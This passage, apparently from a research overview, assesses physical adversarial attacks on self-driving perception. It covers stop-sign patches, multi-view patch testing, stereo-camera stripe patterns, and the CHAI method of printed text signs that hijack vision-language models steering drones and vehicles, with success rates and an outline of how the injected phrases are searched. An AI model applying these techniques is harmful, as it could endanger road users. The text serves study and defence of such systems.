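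Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. Making a false sign appear becomes easier, since one moment is enough. If the car gets m chances to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability fᵢ, the success rates for the whole approach are:

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

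If a detector has five chances to detect a sign during an approach, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance succeeds in 33% of approaches, because it has to work all five times. An attack that makes a false sign appear 20% of the time at each chance succeeds in 67%, since it has to work only once.

The researchers applied a version of these formulas to printed signs filmed for research detectors. One white-box attack hid a stop sign in 87.1% of frames, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 45.1%. Another attack from the same paper, which makes a false sign appear, had a much lower success rate per frame, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%. Against models that the attacks were not computed on, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear.

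Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The car that two attacks fooled had memory, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. Attacks may also have failed because patterns computed on research detectors often don't work on the unknown models in commercial cars. The researchers couldn't separate the two causes because they could see only the display, not what the detector found in each frame.

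The cars also drove at only 5 miles an hour, the limit on the parking-garage roof where the test took place. In the researchers' model, a low speed helps the car by giving it more chances to memorise the sign. The number of chances, m, is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it takes to memorise a sign. If that distance were 45 metres (an invented figure) and memorising took one second, the car would get about 20 chances at 5 miles an hour and 3.4 at 30. A pattern that works 90% of the time at each chance would then succeed in 12% of slow approaches and 70% of fast ones. Nobody has repeated the test at road speed.

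### One patch, thousands of viewpoints

System tests are expensive, so they usually cover one road and one line of approach. *AdvScene*, published in May 2026, covers other viewpoints by building a three-dimensional computer model of a real scene from photographs taken from many positions. It attaches a patch to an object in the model, and the patch stays fixed while the virtual camera moves to any position.

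They checked the method by printing patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs, and taking about 300 photographs of each. For comparison, they tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image. The table gives targeted success rates on an image classifier.

| Distance and angle from straight on | Photographs of the print | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
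|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Simulations with the pasted patch overestimate the success rate by only 6.4 points on average, but they give a rate of 60% at close, steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked. Many of the simulated success rates in this field come from pasted patches. The reconstruction is much more accurate at close range but overestimates success beyond 3 metres, so its average is nearly perfect partly because its errors cancel out. The high rate for steep angles at 1 to 3 metres is odd, and may depend on which of the seven objects appear in those photographs.

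The authors then used standard techniques to make patches for 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, and rendered about 2,500 views of each scene. They computed each patch from a single starting view. Targeted attacks worked best near that view and weakened quickly as the camera moved sideways, up or away. Rolling the camera mattered less, since it leaves the patch's visible area almost unchanged. Larger patches worked better but failed at the same steep angles. For attacks meant to hide an object, the authors subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch.

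In the street scenes, success also depended on which way the camera moved. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so shifting the camera one way gives a more head-on view of the sign, and shifting it the other way gives a more oblique one.

Of the techniques compared, only EOT substantially widened the range of views from which a patch worked. Without it, a patch almost never worked away from its starting view. Most of EOT's benefit came from simulating changes in position, size and perspective, while simulating only blur and camera noise achieved almost nothing. Penalties for hard-to-print colours and for roughness made little difference.

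An L2 penalty also made little difference. The success curves for no, low, medium and high penalties nearly coincide, and the authors conclude that an attacker can reduce a patch's L2 norm and still have it work from nearly as many views. In 2018, by contrast, Chen and colleagues nearly eliminated a printed attack by doubling their L2 penalty. Both results could be right, since Chen and colleagues altered most of a sign and attacked a detector, while the patches here cover 20% of an object and attack a classifier. Much also depends on how far each penalty shrank the perturbation. A penalty too weak to change the patch would leave the success curves nearly identical even if the norm mattered.

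### Signs that a model can read

Perturbation norms are not a useful measure of some attacks. Some experimental robots and vehicles choose actions using vision-language models, which take in images and text together. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that places a sign with a written instruction in the camera's view. The model may treat the words as a command.

The attacker needs no gradients. A language model suggests short phrases, a program pastes each one into sample images, and the target's answers guide the next suggestions. A second search chooses the phrase and colours together, because colour can change the result. In one example, a driving model followed a word in one colour scheme but not in another.

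The researchers tested the signs on three tasks: choosing a landing site for a drone, driving, and following a car from the air. On images that the search had not used, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the attacker's chosen answer 71% to 91% of the time with the sign, depending on the task, and at most 2% of the time without it. The effect was less clear on InternVL, a smaller open model, which gave the chosen answer in the driving task 51% of the time with the sign and 33% without it.

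These figures come from images with the sign pasted in. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the landing attack succeeded 92% of the time in a flight simulator where the model's answers steered the drone. In the physical test, the team placed printed signs in front of a robotic vehicle and reported a success rate of at least 87%. The model controlled the vehicle frame by frame, without the tracking and memory of a production car.

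Shuffling small pieces of such a sign on a plain wall would leave all four norms unchanged but make the instruction unreadable. It is also hard to say whether the sign counts as detectable. Anyone can see it, and a program can easily find the lettering, but a street is full of legitimate lettering, so a filter would have to determine whether the words are meant for the machine and whether the machine should follow them.

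### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side. A program finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted, a quantity called the disparity. The depth is then:

Z = f · B / disparity

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. Suppose f · B is 200. A point that shifts by 20 pixels is 10 metres away. If it lies on stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, however, the neighbouring stripes look just as good a match. Choosing one of them changes the disparity to 15 or 25 pixels and the depth to 13.3 or 8 metres.

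Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control this error. They trace the error to how the cameras sample the scene into pixels and how manufacturers calibrate the two lenses. On one commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns moved an obstacle's estimated position up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a physical driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

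The attack doesn't need adversarial machine learning, though it also affects neural networks that estimate depth. The pattern needs enough contrast for the cameras to record it, but the error comes from its regular spacing, which pixel norms don't measure.

In the driving test, researchers projected the pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident. The fault is therefore a safety problem even without an attacker, and a passer-by would have little reason to find the pattern suspicious. The team developed defences that recognise repeated patterns and keep the system from choosing a wrong match.

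### Is the practical threat overstated?

In 2017 researchers were debating whether a moving camera defeats a printed pattern. EOT and the drive-by tests answered much of that question, and the debate shifted to whole systems. Those who consider the threat overstated can now point to attacks that failed in 28 of 30 tests on production cars, and to patches that stop working a few steps from the view they were made for. Some high success rates also shrink once researchers subtract what the model misses without an attack, as with the stop signs that YOLO v2 could not detect beyond 20 metres.

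Present tests may understate the threat, mostly because of what they left out. The commercial test covered only hiding attacks, which a car's memory makes harder. It used patterns designed to fool a detector alone, not a detector followed by a tracker, and it ran at a walking pace or little more. Attacks that use written instructions or stripes avoid the hardest part of the older attacks because they don't need a delicate pattern that survives printing and works on an unknown network. If a vehicle acts on a vision-language model's output frame by frame, one misread frame can be enough for an attack to succeed.

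The evidence so far favours the sceptics on stickers meant to hide signs from today's production cars. It is much less informative about false signs, or about vehicles built around language models.

Several measurements would narrow the disagreement. For a car with a tracker, the longest run of missed frames before the braking distance matters more than the average over the whole approach. For a car with a memory, researchers need the success rate per approach at ordinary road speeds, for both hidden and false signs. Both tests need an unaltered or harmless object as a control. Researchers should ultimately measure the vehicle's behavior, because a missing dashboard symbol is less serious than a missed stop, and a driver may notice the sign anyway. Repeating a test with the other sensors switched off would show how much of the protection comes from them.

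The most informative missing test may be to try the 2023 redesign from Wang's group on a production car, as the group did with other methods in 2024. The redesign made a simulated car run stop signs in about 70% of runs, but its effect on a production car is unknown. The 2024 test included only methods that published results had shown to work on models they were not computed for, and nobody had shown that for the redesign.
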